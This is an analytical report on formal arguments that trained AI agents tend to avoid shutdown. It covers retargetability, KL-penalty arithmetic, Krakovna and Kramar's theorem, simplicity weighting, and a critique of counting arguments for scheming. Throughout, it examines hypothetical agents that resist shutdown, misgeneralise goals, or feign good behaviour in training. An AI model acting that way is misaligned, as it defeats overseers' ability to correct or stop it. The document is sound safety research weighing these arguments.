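Rewards built from features can make the result stronger or weaker. Suppose a robot can turn left to reach two red rooms, or right to reach one blue room and two yellow ones, and then stays in one room forever. If each room has its own value, the best room is on the right in three fifths of the rearrangements of those values. If only the colour matters, the share rises to two thirds, because two of the three colours are on the right.

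If the reward depends only on whether the robot is on or off, the number of rooms it can reach doesn't matter, because they all count as "on". There are two values to rearrange, and half of the arrangements favour being off. If each of a thousand rooms had its own value, the arrangements that favour staying on would outnumber those that favour being off by a thousand to one.

Some features prevent the theorem from applying at all. For example, the reward might be ax + by, where x and y are the robot's coordinates when it stops. Going right takes it to (1, 1), and going left takes it to (−1, −1). The robot should go right if a + b is positive and left if it is negative. Swapping a and b never changes the sum, so no permutation of the weights can switch the choice. How likely the robot is to go left depends entirely on how likely the developer is to choose weights with a negative sum, which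 the theorem does not cover.

In a strategy game where an agent earns a weighted sum of the wood, iron and food it holds at the end, almost any positive weight gives it a reason to survive and control territory. As with the cleaning and coffee-making rewards in the early draft of the 2021 theorems, the agent would do this because the task requires it, not because of a count over rearrangements.

### Whether better training is more retargetable

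Turner and Tadepalli argue that training methods become easier to retarget as they improve. One of their examples is DQN, a deep reinforcement learning method from 2015, which scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge* and never got the first key. It never reached the other rooms, so rewards for items there could not affect what it learned. Their other example, Go-Explore, published in 2021, returns to promising places to explore from there and is good at finding rare rewards. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect that changing the reward weights of the items would change where it goes.

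They make the same point with a simpler reward. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for being in the starting position and 0 everywhere else, nearly any algorithm will learn to stay put. Moving the 1 to the end of the game changes what the agent learns to do only if the algorithm is good enough to finish the game. They think the same holds outside games, and wrote in 2022 that the reinforcement learning agents of the time were safe because those agents could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. On this view, the safety of weak systems is little evidence that strong ones will be safe.

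This is a good argument against taking comfort from a system's incompetence. An algorithm that can't find a way to avoid shutdown will accept it under every reward, just like the stubborn procedure, and better exploration removes that obstacle. But Turner and Tadepalli call the broader claim speculation, and it has a gap. Retargetability concerns a particular pair of sets. If developers can redirect a model from writing French to writing German, or from chess to programming, they have shown that they can retarget it between kinds of obedient behaviour, but not that an ordinary change of reward would redirect it from accepting correction to resisting it. A general-purpose system has to be flexible across tasks, but it could still stop when told to in all of them.

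Researchers can check whether training is retargetable by training a system with one reward, swapping the rewards assigned to two outcomes, training a fresh copy, and seeing whether the behaviour switches. Turner and Tadepalli's conditions identify which swaps need testing.

### Applying the conditions to RLHF

In RLHF, rewards come from human judgments rather than from an orbit, so the set of plausible rewards depends on what people tend to approve of. Suppose one of these rewards gives a high score to stopping when asked and a low score to carrying on regardless. Its rearrangement swaps the two scores. If no plausible set of human ratings would produce that rearrangement, it lies outside Θ, and the theorem does not apply to the original reward.

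The critics' argument is incomplete, because a reward can go wrong without being a full rearrangement of the intended one. A developer might score an agent on whether its program passes a set of tests, without considering what happens when a user asks it to stop halfway. Stopping then earns 0 and carrying on earns 1. This reward is plausible, and it favours ignoring the user. How often developers make such mistakes, and how often they catch them, depends on engineering practice and can't be determined by a symmetry argument.

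Swapping rewards may also fail to switch the behaviour at all. Fine-tuning often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model developers start with. The usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the base model's. A number b sets how strongly the penalty counts against the reward.

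Suppose a model has one decision to make, whether to comply with a request to stop or to refuse, and the base model complies with probability 0.99. Let Δ be the reward for refusing minus the reward for complying, and let p be the trained model's probability of refusing. Apart from a constant, training then maximises

pΔ − b[p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99)]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

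ln(p/(1 − p)) = Δ/b − ln 99

Refusal is more likely than compliance when the right-hand side is positive, that is, when Δ is greater than b ln 99, or about 4.6b. The next table shows the case where refusing earns 1 more than complying.

| Penalty strength b | Reward advantage needed | Probability of refusing when Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
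| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.996 |

With b at 0.5, the model usually complies when complying earns 1 more than not complying, and it still usually complies after the two rewards are swapped, so the procedure is not retargetable. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, any b above roughly 0.22 makes the model comply more often than not under every possible reward, so it behaves much like the stubborn procedure.

Turner and Tadepalli's general result does not cover this case, because the choice depends on each response's initial probability as well as its value. They come closest with a conjecture about quantilisers, which rank the options by value and then pick at random from the top fraction q, using some base distribution. They prove the tendency when the base distribution is uniform, and conjecture that it also holds when every option in B is at least as probable under the base distribution as every option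 in A. A base model that refuses 1% of the time falls far short of that requirement. If refusing has the higher value and q is 10%, the top tenth consists of the 1% of responses that refuse and another 9% that comply, so the quantiliser still complies nine times out of ten.

The penalty also changes the effect of having more options. In Theorem 3.6, more ways of resisting mean a larger majority. But if the base model's 1% is spread evenly over a thousand ways of refusing, and the reward favours only one of them, that one needs an advantage of about 11.5b, compared with 4.6b when there was only one way to refuse. Adding options makes each one harder to reach, because they share the same small probability. This fits Thorstad's view that the number of alternatives matters little.

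The same problem applies to plans with several steps. If resisting takes three actions in a row, each with a probability of 0.01 under the base model, the whole plan has a starting probability of one in a million. It then needs an advantage of about 13.8b over everything else the model might do.

### When the penalty is weak

Defenders of the result can reply that long reinforcement learning on tasks uses weak penalties, because developers can't heavily penalize a model for behaving differently from the base model if they want it to solve problems that the base model almost never solves. With b at 0.01, an advantage of only 0.046 is enough to make refusal the more likely choice, and with no penalty, any advantage is enough if training finds the best policy. A system trained this way is much more like the agents that Turner and Tadepalli describe than a lightly fine-tuned chatbot is.

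Several rounds of training can also overcome a strong penalty. With b at 0.5 and Δ at 1, one round raises the probability of refusing from 0.01 to about 0.07. If developers use the resulting model as the base for another round with the same reward, the probability rises to about 0.36, and a third round raises it to about 0.80. Each round looks cautious when compared only with the model it started from. The advantage needed also depends on the assumed compliance rate of 0.99, and falls from 4.6b to about 0.4b if the base model complies only 60% of the time.

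When the penalty is weak, the reward largely determines whether the agent stops, but it can favor either choice. The agent that loses its reward for passing tests when it stops has a Δ of 1, and with b at 0.1 it will almost always carry on. If its developers notice this and reward it for stopping instead, Δ becomes −1, and the same weak penalty brings the probability of refusing to stop below one in a million. Retargetability therefore makes mistakes in the reward more harmful and corrections more effective. To conclude that such systems will probably resist their developers, one also has to show that the mistakes will persist despite attempts to correct them.

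This calculation assumes that the choice comes up during training. Rewards in rooms that DQN never entered had no effect on it, and the same holds for any system, since a reward for an event that never happens in training cannot change the network. Developers can train a model on requests to stop a programming task, but they can't let it repeatedly seize control of a data centre and score the results. Swapping the rewards for such outcomes would therefore not change training. The system's behaviour when it first has the chance to seize control depends on how it generalises from the situations it was trained on.

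## Goals consistent with training: the 2023 shutdown theorem

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give the most direct reply to the objection that training does not pick goals at random. They accept that training shapes an agent's goal, and consider only goals consistent with the agent's behavior in training. These goals can still disagree about new situations. Krakovna and Kramar prove that an agent whose goal is chosen at random from this set will probably avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation.

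This theorem counts learned goals, whereas the 2022 theorem counted inputs such as training rewards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says this change "moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility rather than discharging it". That slightly overstates the change, because Krakovna and Kramar add an assumption about training but still assume that the agent acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned.

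### The training-compatible goal set

Suppose developers train a robot to deliver parcels in one building and then send it to another that it has never seen. Krakovna and Kramar divide the states of the environment into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. A reward function belongs to the training-compatible goal set if, in every visited state, the action the trained agent takes is the best available under that function.

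If the robot always delivered to the front desk, the goals consistent with its training may include both delivering parcels and reaching the front desk. A robot with the second goal would look well trained until someone moved the delivery point. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system trained with correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. They have observed this in the video game CoinRun.

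The set also contains much stranger goals. One could match the delivery goal everywhere in the old building but reward the robot for sitting in a broom cupboard in the new one. Everything the robot did in training is consistent with this goal. The set even includes the goal that values every state at zero, because all actions are equally good under that goal, so whatever the robot did was optimal.

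### How the proof works

The robot is now in the lobby of the new building. It can switch itself off permanently, or it can go to any of nine rooms and stay there. It can't get back to the old building. No reward is negative, and the robot receives the reward for being off only once, when it shuts down. In the 2021 theorems, an agent that had shut down kept receiving that reward at every step.

The proof starts from the fact that the rewards of unvisited states did not affect training. Shuffling the rewards within the new building turns any goal in the training-compatible set into a goal that still fits everything the robot did in the old building, so the shuffled goal is also in the set.

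Now suppose that one of these goals makes shutdown optimal. Let T be its reward for being off and r its reward for one of the rooms. Krakovna and Kramar define the expected discounted visit count of the room as

V = E[1(s₁ = room) + γ·1(s₂ = room) + γ²·1(s₃ = room) + ...]

where each term 1(...) equals 1 if the robot is in the room at that step and 0 otherwise. A robot that goes straight to the room and stays there has V = 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ).

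Shutting down earns γT, and going to the room earns at least γrV, because no other state has a negative reward. Since shutdown is optimal, T is at least rV. If V is greater than 1, then T is greater than r, unless both are zero. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down earns only γr, while going to the room earns at least γTV, which is more, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

For example, let γ be 0.5, so that V is 2. If being off is worth 10 and the room is worth 4, shutdown is better, because it brings 10 and the room brings 4 × 2 = 8. After the swap, shutdown brings 4 and the room brings 10 × 2 = 20, so the room is better.

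The robot has nine rooms, so each goal that favours shutdown has nine such swaps. Each swap moves the highest of these rewards to a different room, so no two swaps produce the same goal. By Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem, at least nine goals in every orbit therefore avoid shutdown for each one that favours it. Leaving ties aside, the share that avoids shutdown is at least n/(n + 1) with n rooms, or 90% with nine.

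The proof runs into a problem with goals under which nothing in the new building has any value. If the robot cares only about parcels on the front desk of the old building, the off state and all nine rooms are worth zero, so swapping their values changes nothing. Such a robot has no reason to resist or seek shutdown. This case is negligible if rewards vary continuously, but a goal about a few specific things could easily have this form.

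### The six assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and say they would like future work to relax them and investigate how likely they are to hold:

1. The agent learns a goal during training.
2. Training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible set.
3. There are finitely many states and actions.
4. No state has a negative reward.
5. The discount rate is high.
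6. The new situation is very different from training, in that the agent cannot get from it to any state it visited in training.

The finiteness assumption probably matters least. The discount rate γ doesn't need to be very high, since the proof only requires V to be greater than 1. If the robot reaches a room on its second step and then stays there, any γ above 0.5 is enough. If it reaches the room on its tenth step, γ has to be above about 0.82.

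The sixth assumption also covers the shutdown state, which makes it more restrictive than it looks. If developers switched the robot off during training, and "off" is the same state in both buildings, then the robot has already visited that state. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a room could then change what was optimal in the old building, so the swapped goal might no longer fit the training. Treating "off" in the new building as a separate state avoids this problem, but it assumes that nothing the robot learned about shutdown in the old building has any bearing on the new one.

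The shuffling step also needs a condition that is missing from the list. Suppose the old building has a door to the new one, which the robot never opened. A shuffled goal might put a very large reward on a room behind that door. The robot's behaviour in training would then not be optimal for this goal, because it should have opened the door, so the goal drops out of the set. The proof therefore needs the training states and the unvisited states to be unreachable from each other. This assumption is reasonable when people move a system from one environment to another, but less so when the agent could have reached the new situation by itself.

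Critics attack the random draw more than any other assumption. One problem is that a uniform draw is not well defined when each reward can be any nonnegative number, because probability can't be spread evenly over an unlimited range. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, suggests bounding and rounding the rewards, which leaves a finite set of possible values. As with the 2021 theorems, the draw doesn't have to be uniform, as long as swapping the rewards of the off state and a room doesn't change a goal's probability.

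### What happens when the agent is patient

But the random draw hardly matters for a patient agent. The calculations from here to the end of the discussion of negative rewards are this report's, not Krakovna and Kramar's.

Suppose being off gives a single reward of 1,000 and a room gives a reward of 1 at every step. Staying in the room forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ), which is more than 1,000 once γ is above 0.999. For any goal that gives a positive reward to a room the robot can reach and stay in, there is likewise some level of patience above which the robot avoids shutdown, because repeated rewards, however small, eventually add up to more than any single reward. This argument doesn't require swaps, orbits or a count of alternatives, and it holds however training distributes such goals.

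The next table shows how quickly this effect grows when the robot can reach every room in one step and the rewards for the rooms and for being off are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With n rooms, the probability that shutdown is optimal is (1 − γ)ⁿ/(n + 1).

| Rooms | Minimum share avoiding shutdown, from the theorem | Share when γ = 0.5 | Share when γ = 0.9 | Share when γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
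| 1 | 50% | 75% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 91.7% | 99.7% | 99.997% |
| 9 | 90% | 99.98% | over 99.99999% | over 99.99999% |

A robot with one room and a discount factor γ of 0.99 avoids shutdown more reliably than the theorem guarantees for a robot with nine rooms. Most of the effect comes from rewarding the agent once for shutting down but repeatedly for continuing, although the theorem is stated in terms of how many options the agent has.

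This also suggests that the result depends less on the sixth assumption than one might think. If the robot could return to the old building, and its goal gave a positive reward to a place there where it could stay, a patient robot would have one more reason to remain switched on.

The result still depends on the discount factor, γ. At any fixed γ below 1, a large enough reward for shutting down will make the robot shut down. When γ is 0.999, staying in a room that gives a reward of 1 per step is worth 1,000 in total, so a robot that values shutdown at a million will switch itself off. But a developer who relies on this has to know roughly how patient the system is and how much it values everything else.

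### Allowing negative rewards

If staying on can have a negative value, patience can favor shutdown. Suppose being off is worth −2, counted once, and the only room is worth −1 at every step. With γ at 0.9, staying in the room is worth −10 in total, so the robot shuts down. After the swap, being off is worth −1 and staying in the room is worth −20, which makes shutdown even more attractive. The proof relies on the swap to reverse the robot's choice, and here it doesn't.

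Adding a constant to every reward until none is negative does not avoid the problem, because it can change the agent's choice when some options bring more rewards than others. Suppose being off gives a single reward of 0, and two rooms give −1 and −2 per step. The robot shuts down. If we add 2 to every reward, being off gives 2 and the rooms give 1 and 0 per step, so any robot with γ above 0.5 heads for the room that gives 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, similarly found that rescaling and shifting rewards can turn AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a reinforcement learning agent, from suicidal to self-preserving.

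How often a patient agent would accept shutdown then depends on whether the rewards for carrying on tend to have the same sign. Suppose there are ten rooms in which the robot could remain, and each room's reward is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. A very patient robot shuts down only if all ten rewards are negative, which has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. Suppose instead that the rewards are perfectly correlated, because the robot has learned either a negative or a positive reward for acting at all. All ten rewards then have the same sign, and the probability of shutdown is 1/2. With twenty rooms, the probability falls to about one in a million if the rewards are independent, but stays at 1/2 if they are perfectly correlated.

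The paid-once convention affects some of these numbers but not the conclusion about correlation. The next table gives the probability that shutdown is optimal for a very patient robot with ten rooms. The reward for being off has the same distribution as each room's reward and is independent of the rooms' rewards. "Identical" means all ten rooms have the same reward.

| Rewards of the ten rooms | Off state pays once | Off state pays at every step |
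|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative, independent | 0 | 1/11 |
| Nonnegative, identical | 0 | 1/2 |
| Symmetric around zero, independent | 1/1024 | 1/11 |
| Symmetric around zero, identical | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Even a slight correlation between signs can matter more than the count. If training produces a shared sign in one run out of ten and independent signs in the other nine, the chance of shutdown when the reward is given only once is about 5%, roughly fifty times the chance under full independence. Nearly all of that 5% comes from the runs with a shared sign.

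In practice, rewards do sometimes all have the same sign, at least when the reward function is learned from data. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) studies a method that trains an agent to copy an expert. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the agent's actions from the expert's, and the agent earns reward when the discriminator misclassifies its actions as the expert's. One common formula for this reward is always positive and another is always negative, while the end of an episode implicitly counts as zero.

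Agents trained with the positive formula tended to stay in the environment and collect more reward instead of finishing the task, while those trained with the negative formula hurried to end the episode. In simple grid worlds where reaching the target was the only way to end the episode, agents learned the task with the negative formula even when the discriminator's output was stuck at 0.5 and carried no information about the expert. In grid worlds with other ways to end the episode, such as opening the wrong door, agents learned worse policies with the negative formula.

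*DERAIL* (2020), a set of test environments for such methods, isolates the effect in an environment with three states. An agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or go to the third and end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A method biased towards negative rewards will do well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

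The learned rewards in these cases are training signals, so they don't show what goals an agent has after training. But they do show that a single design choice can set the sign of the reward in every state, including unvisited ones. Assuming that each state's reward is drawn independently rules out this pattern.

A penalty for acting doesn't make an agent easy to interrupt, though. Suppose a robot incurs a penalty of 1 for each step and gets a single reward of 10 for finishing its delivery, which takes five steps. If the robot barely discounts future reward, carrying on is worth about 5 and being off is worth 0, so it will resist shutdown until it has delivered the parcel and accept it afterwards. People usually want to switch off a malfunctioning system before it has finished.

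### Whether experience carries over

Thorstad uses his point about decent people and extra crimes to argue against the random draw. Suppose you find someone's pet albino snake unattended. You have never been in this situation, but you will almost certainly walk away. In his view, if people learned goals in the way the theorem assumes, then even if you had learned not to steal garden snakes, a goal that favours walking away from the albino snake would be no more likely than its counterpart that favours stealing it.

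Thorstad argues that leading AI systems don't learn like this either. They learn general features of situations, such as what counts as theft, and apply them imperfectly to new cases. A system that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations may therefore honour one in an unfamiliar situation, especially if the request is urgent and comes with good reasons. Thorstad accepts that developers may be giving systems dangerously little experience of shutdown requests. But he points out that the theorem doesn't show that they are, because it treats every unvisited state as equally unrelated to training, however much experience the agent has had.

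This is a strong objection to the 90% figure, but it less clearly defeats the argument from patience, which doesn't need a random draw. A robot might learn to place a high value on shutting down on request in every building, yet still prefer an endless supply of small rewards from the rooms. To make a very patient robot stop, training would have to give it a goal under which carrying on after such a request is worthless or bad. The theorem assumes nonnegative rewards, so even before anyone draws a goal at random, it excludes goals that make carrying on bad. Such goals are one of the most natural ways to describe an agent that minds disobeying.

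### The exchange with Turner

Krakovna posted the result online. Turner, who by then regretted much of his own work on power-seeking, replied that the result did not apply to the trained networks he cared about, such as large language models. He also objected to the phrase "training-compatible goal set" because it could lead readers to confuse training rewards with goals.

Krakovna agreed that learning a goal from the set was a strong assumption that might not hold. She said the result concerned standard reinforcement learning and was not meant to cover language models, although some version of it might hold for fine-tuned ones. Turner saw no formal assumption that excluded fine-tuning until someone pointed out that fine-tuning uses a KL penalty, which the theorem lacks. He also thought the theorem's assumptions failed in ordinary reinforcement learning.

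Turner's evidence came from a network trained to guide a mouse to cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network tended to head for that corner, and sometimes for the cheese. Turner had predicted something like this because he expected the network to develop motivations tied to whatever had accompanied reward in training. A random training-compatible goal could reward any square in a new maze, so it would seldom produce this behaviour. In a maze of 15 by 15 squares, a goal that rewards one random square has a one in nine chance of rewarding a square in that corner. The chance of it doing so in ten new mazes in a row is about one in 3.5 billion.

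Another commenter thought Turner was interpreting "goal" too strictly. In the commenter's view, the proof requires only that a network behave optimally for some reward function, not that it represent that function internally. Krakovna agreed and offered to reword the assumption about internal representations. Turner replied that one can nearly always find a reward function that fits a network's behaviour afterwards, and that his complaint was about predicting the behaviour beforehand.

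Krakovna's main answer was that the theorem isn't meant to predict everything an agent will do in a new situation. It could fail to predict where the mouse goes and still correctly predict that the agent avoids shutdown. She also thought that Turner's motivations could count as training-compatible goals under a broader definition, and that agents with such motivations would probably seek power to some degree, because power is correlated with many kinds of reward. If an agent learned several goals and followed different ones in different situations, she thought the random draw could cover that too. The set could also include goals for which the agent's training behaviour was not optimal, as long as shuffling the unvisited rewards never removed a goal from the set.

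That last condition is enough for counting goals but not for predicting what the agent will do. The maze network's tendency to head for the top right corner has a shuffled version that heads for the bottom left. Both can belong to the broader set, but training produced the first, and Turner had good reason to expect it. If motivations depend on what was correlated with reward, shuffled versions are not equally likely, and the share of goals that avoid shutdown no longer gives the probability that the agent will avoid it.

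Turner agreed that, given its assumptions, the theorem predicts that agents will avoid shutdown. But he thought the assumptions were improbable, so he denied that the theorem makes this outcome probable for real systems. He still considered power-seeking reasonably likely and expected agents with many context-dependent motivations to converge on similar means, but he saw no valid argument for that in the theorem. Krakovna's suggestion that power goes along with reward could supply such an argument, although it would depend on which behaviours training rewards. A system that earned most of its reward by finishing tasks without interruption would support her expectation much better than one that often earned reward for stopping.

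## What happens when simple goals are given more weight

One response to the complaint about equal weights is to still count goals but give simple ones more weight. Training might well produce a robot whose goal is a clean room, but it is much less likely to produce one whose goal assigns an unrelated number to every arrangement of the furniture. If most of the weight on simple goals falls on those that favour avoiding shutdown, the theorems' conclusion still holds.

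The usual measure of simplicity is description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. A goal's description length K is the number of bits in the shortest program that takes a state and returns the reward the goal assigns to it. The program for "1 if the room is clean, 0 otherwise" can be short, but a goal that gives a thousand states unrelated rewards needs a long program, because the program has to list each reward.

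Simplicity weighting gives each goal a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the goal. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a goal with a 30-bit program gets 1/1,024 the weight of a goal with a 20-bit program. The weight equals the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit, which is 2^−20 for a particular 20-bit program.

The computer must be able to detect where each program ends, so no program can be the beginning of another. If 0 is a complete program, every other program must start with 1. A language whose programs are 0, 10 and 11 has no room for a fourth, and its weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 add up to 1. By Kraft's inequality, the total can never be more than 1. So only a few goals can have short descriptions in any one language.

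### Turner's argument about simple goals

The 2021 theorems cover simplicity weighting in one sense, because most rearranged versions of the weighting favour seeking power. But a rearranged version may give the most weight to complex goals. Turner wanted a result about the simplicity weighting itself, and argued in 2021 that it can't give power-seeking goals negligible weight compared with other goals.

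He compared choosing a goal to the first click in Minesweeper, a game in which some tiles hide mines. Suppose that every safe tile has a mine at its mirror image across the diagonal. Adding a few bits of code to swap the two coordinates then turns any program that picks a safe tile into one that picks a mine. The simplest program that picks a mine is therefore at most a few bits longer than the simplest one that picks a safe tile.

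For goals, the swap is one of the permutations from the 2021 theorems. If describing and applying the permutation takes C bits, power-seeking goals have at least 2^−C times the total weight of goals that favour the less powerful option. When C is 15, this minimum ratio is 1/32,768. Turner thought the true ratio was probably much larger, because the proof uses only one permutation and leaves out every power-seeking goal that has a short description of its own.

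Turner also claimed at first that C was the same for every environment. But the program in his proof finds a suitable permutation by trying all of them, and it needs a description of the environment to test them against. He corrected the claim and acknowledged that the bound weakens as environments get more complex. One critic estimated that even a very simple environment would take well over 100 bits to describe, and 2^−100 is too small to be useful.

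To strengthen the argument, Rohin Shah suggested that if a goal has N power-seeking rearrangements, each only slightly longer to describe than the original, then together they should outweigh it. The same critic replied that specifying one of N rearrangements takes about log₂ N bits, so each has roughly 1/N of the original's weight and the advantage disappears. Shah withdrew the claim but still thought similar results would probably hold in practice.

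### Why extra options stop helping

One can turn the critic's reply into a general limit. The derivation here is this report's own, not Turner's or the critic's.

Suppose there are n permutations that meet Turner and Tadepalli's conditions. Each one turns any goal R that favours shutdown into a goal that favours survival, and no two of them ever produce the same goal. Let kᵢ be the description length of permutation φᵢ, and let c be the length of the instruction that applies it. One way to compute the rearranged goal is to run the program for R after applying φᵢ, so

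K(φᵢR) ≤ K(R) + kᵢ + c

The weight of the rearranged goal is therefore at least 2^−c × 2^−kᵢ times the weight of R. Adding this up over all the permutations and all the goals that favour shutdown gives

W(survival) ≥ 2^−c × (2^−k₁ + 2^−k₂ + ... + 2^−kₙ) × W(shutdown)

where W is total weight. Under equal weights, the corresponding factor is n, which grows with every new option. Here, Kraft's inequality keeps the sum in brackets from exceeding 1. However many ways there are to survive, the argument can't guarantee survival more than about half of the weight.

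With 1,000 alternatives to shutdown, equal weights guarantee that at least 1,000 of every 1,001 goals, or 99.9%, favour survival. Suppose instead that each swap adds 10 bits to a goal's description, enough to number 1,024 alternatives, and that c is zero. The guaranteed ratio of survival to shutdown is then 1,000 to 1,024, which means that goals favouring survival are guaranteed at least about 49% of the weight.

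| Ways to survive | Bits per swap | Guarantee with equal weights | Guarantee with simplicity weights, c = 0 | Guarantee with simplicity weights, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 66.7% | 50% | 3.0% |
| 9 | 4 | 90% | 36% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.9% | 49.4% | 3.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 99.9999% | 48.8% | 2.9% |

Increasing the number of alternatives from two to a million does not strengthen the guarantee, while five extra bits of instructions nearly eliminate it. This formalizes Thorstad's view that the number of alternatives matters little.

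If training makes each rearranged goal at least r times as likely as the original, the guaranteed ratio is nr to 1, so more options still raise the ratio as long as r stays fixed. But simplicity weighting gives a reason to expect r to fall as n rises.

### How far the true share can be from the guarantee

The figure of 49% is a lower bound, not a prediction, and the actual share can be much higher depending on the language used to describe the goals. For example, suppose each goal values only one ending. One language might encode shutdown as 0 and each of the 1,000 other endings as a 1 followed by a ten-digit binary number. Shutdown then has a weight of 1/2 and the other endings have a combined weight of 1,000/2,048, so survival gets about 49% of the total weight. Another language might encode all 1,001 endings as ten-digit binary numbers, in which case they all have the same weight and survival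 gets 99.9%.

Survival's advantage is also limited, because swapping shutdown with a goal's top-ranked ending turns a goal that favours survival into one that favours shutdown, and this takes the same number of bits. With 10-bit swaps and c at zero, survival can outweigh shutdown by at most 1,000 × 1,024 to 1. Ignoring ties, the share of weight on goals that favour shutdown could therefore be anywhere from about one in a million to about 51%. Knowing that training favours simple goals does little to narrow this range unless we also know which goals have short descriptions.

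The essay *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* gives an extreme case of this dependence on language. In its model, training rules out every goal that fails some test, and simplicity weighting determines the probabilities of the rest. If any remaining goal is catastrophic, some choice of the computer used to define simplicity makes that goal almost certain.

For example, a computer could output the catastrophic goal for the programs 0, 10, 110 and so on, up to nine 1s followed by a 0. If a program starts with ten 1s, the computer ignores them and runs the rest normally. It can still compute anything that an ordinary computer can, but random coin flips produce the catastrophic goal at least 1,023 times out of 1,024. If the computer favors a harmless goal instead, they produce the catastrophic one at most 1 time in 1,024. Nobody would design such a computer, but a difference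 of a few bits is enough to reverse the majority in the examples above, and ordinary programming languages easily differ by that much.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) describes two well-known problems with this kind of weighting. The weights depend on a choice of computer, and no program can calculate them exactly. A common response to the first problem is that weightings based on different computers converge as more data come in. This helps with predicting more data of the same kind, but it doesn't help much with goals that recommend the same actions throughout training and different actions only afterwards, because more training data of the same kind would fit those goals equally well.

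A reader of the essay doubted that we should expect learned goals to be simple, because training depends on an enormous amount of data and what a system learns might be about as complex as the information in that data. This seems right for a system's knowledge. A goal could still be much simpler than the knowledge the system uses to pursue it, but someone would need to show that training produces goals like this.

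A commenter on Turner's argument suggested comparing power-seeking goals with the goals that people want AI systems to have, which might take many bits to describe. This comparison may matter more for safety than the one between survival and shutdown. Suppose the simplest goal that isn't indifferent between the options is 20 bits shorter than the simplest goal that people would endorse. If a swap adds 15 bits, some power-seeking goal is at least 5 bits shorter than the simplest endorsed goal, so it gets at least 32 times as much weight. Turner found the conclusion plausible but thought the argument needed more work. The argument also assumes that training favors short goals even when people reward the system for something else.

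### How the states are described

A goal's description length and the original count both depend on how states are defined. The same critic argued this point in a long exchange with Turner.

In the earlier lamp example, an agent whose goal concerned everything it saw had four possible histories if it left the wire intact and only one if it cut the wire. Adding a log of the agent's movements turns its choices into an evenly branching tree, with four end states on each side, so IID rewards favour neither choice. The critic argued that one can add such a log to any environment, however complicated, and that doing so shouldn't make instrumental convergence disappear.

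Turner accepted the arithmetic and agreed that there is no instrumental convergence for most goals about the logged environment. But rewards that are IID in the original environment are no longer IID once the log is added, because they give the same value to any two states that differ only in the log. The four end states with a cut wire then all get the same reward, so the probability that leaving the wire alone is best returns to 4/5. Turner thought the goals people would want to give an agent have this kind of structure, so he still expected instrumental convergence in practice, perhaps because of simplicity weighting.

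The critic replied that the log was not unusual, and that a security camera could serve the same purpose. If physics is deterministic and reversible, the exact positions of all the atoms in a room may already reveal everything a robot in it has done. Turner pointed out that the imagined log keeps recording the robot's choices after the robot no longer exists, which a camera can't do. He also said that a log makes it easy to reward any sequence of actions. Without one, it is much harder to write a goal about Pac-Man's screen that makes him start by circling the maze anticlockwise.

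The critic and Turner also disagreed about what giving simple goals more weight would do here. The critic thought only a small fraction of goals about the log would be simple, while Turner thought there were many simple ways to specify such a goal. For example, suppose the goal is for the lamp to be on at the end. Swapping the two halves of the tree gives the goal that the lamp *would* be on if the agent had made the opposite first choice. An agent with this second goal should cut the wire.

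A program that checks whether a state satisfies the second goal must encode how the switch affects the lamp. This takes only a few bits for a lamp but would take a huge number for a city. In a complicated environment, the mirror image of a simple goal about the world can have a very long description, so weighting goals by simplicity can bring back the preference for keeping one's influence that the log had removed.

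Goals about the agent's own conduct are different, because "leave the wire alone, then set the switch to on twice" and "cut the wire, then set the switch to on twice" are about equally long, however complicated the world is. If training teaches an agent rules of conduct instead of goals about outcomes, simplicity therefore gives no general reason to expect the agent to keep its influence. This matters for systems that developers train to follow instructions, since "stop when told to" is a short rule of conduct.

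### Belrose and Pope's parody

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope object to ever predicting what training will produce by counting possibilities. They criticize an argument that Joe Carlsmith discusses in a report on scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own ends later. According to this argument, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, because behaving well for now helps it achieve that goal later, while a system that values good behavior for its own sake needs a more specific goal. There are therefore "more" schemers, so other things equal, one should expect training to produce one.

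Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument about overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. Their example is a network that was trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers and learned to generalise to new ones. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get all 992 training problems right has more than 430 million digits. The share of those functions that also get at least half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Counting functions would therefore wrongly predict that the network would do very badly on new problems.

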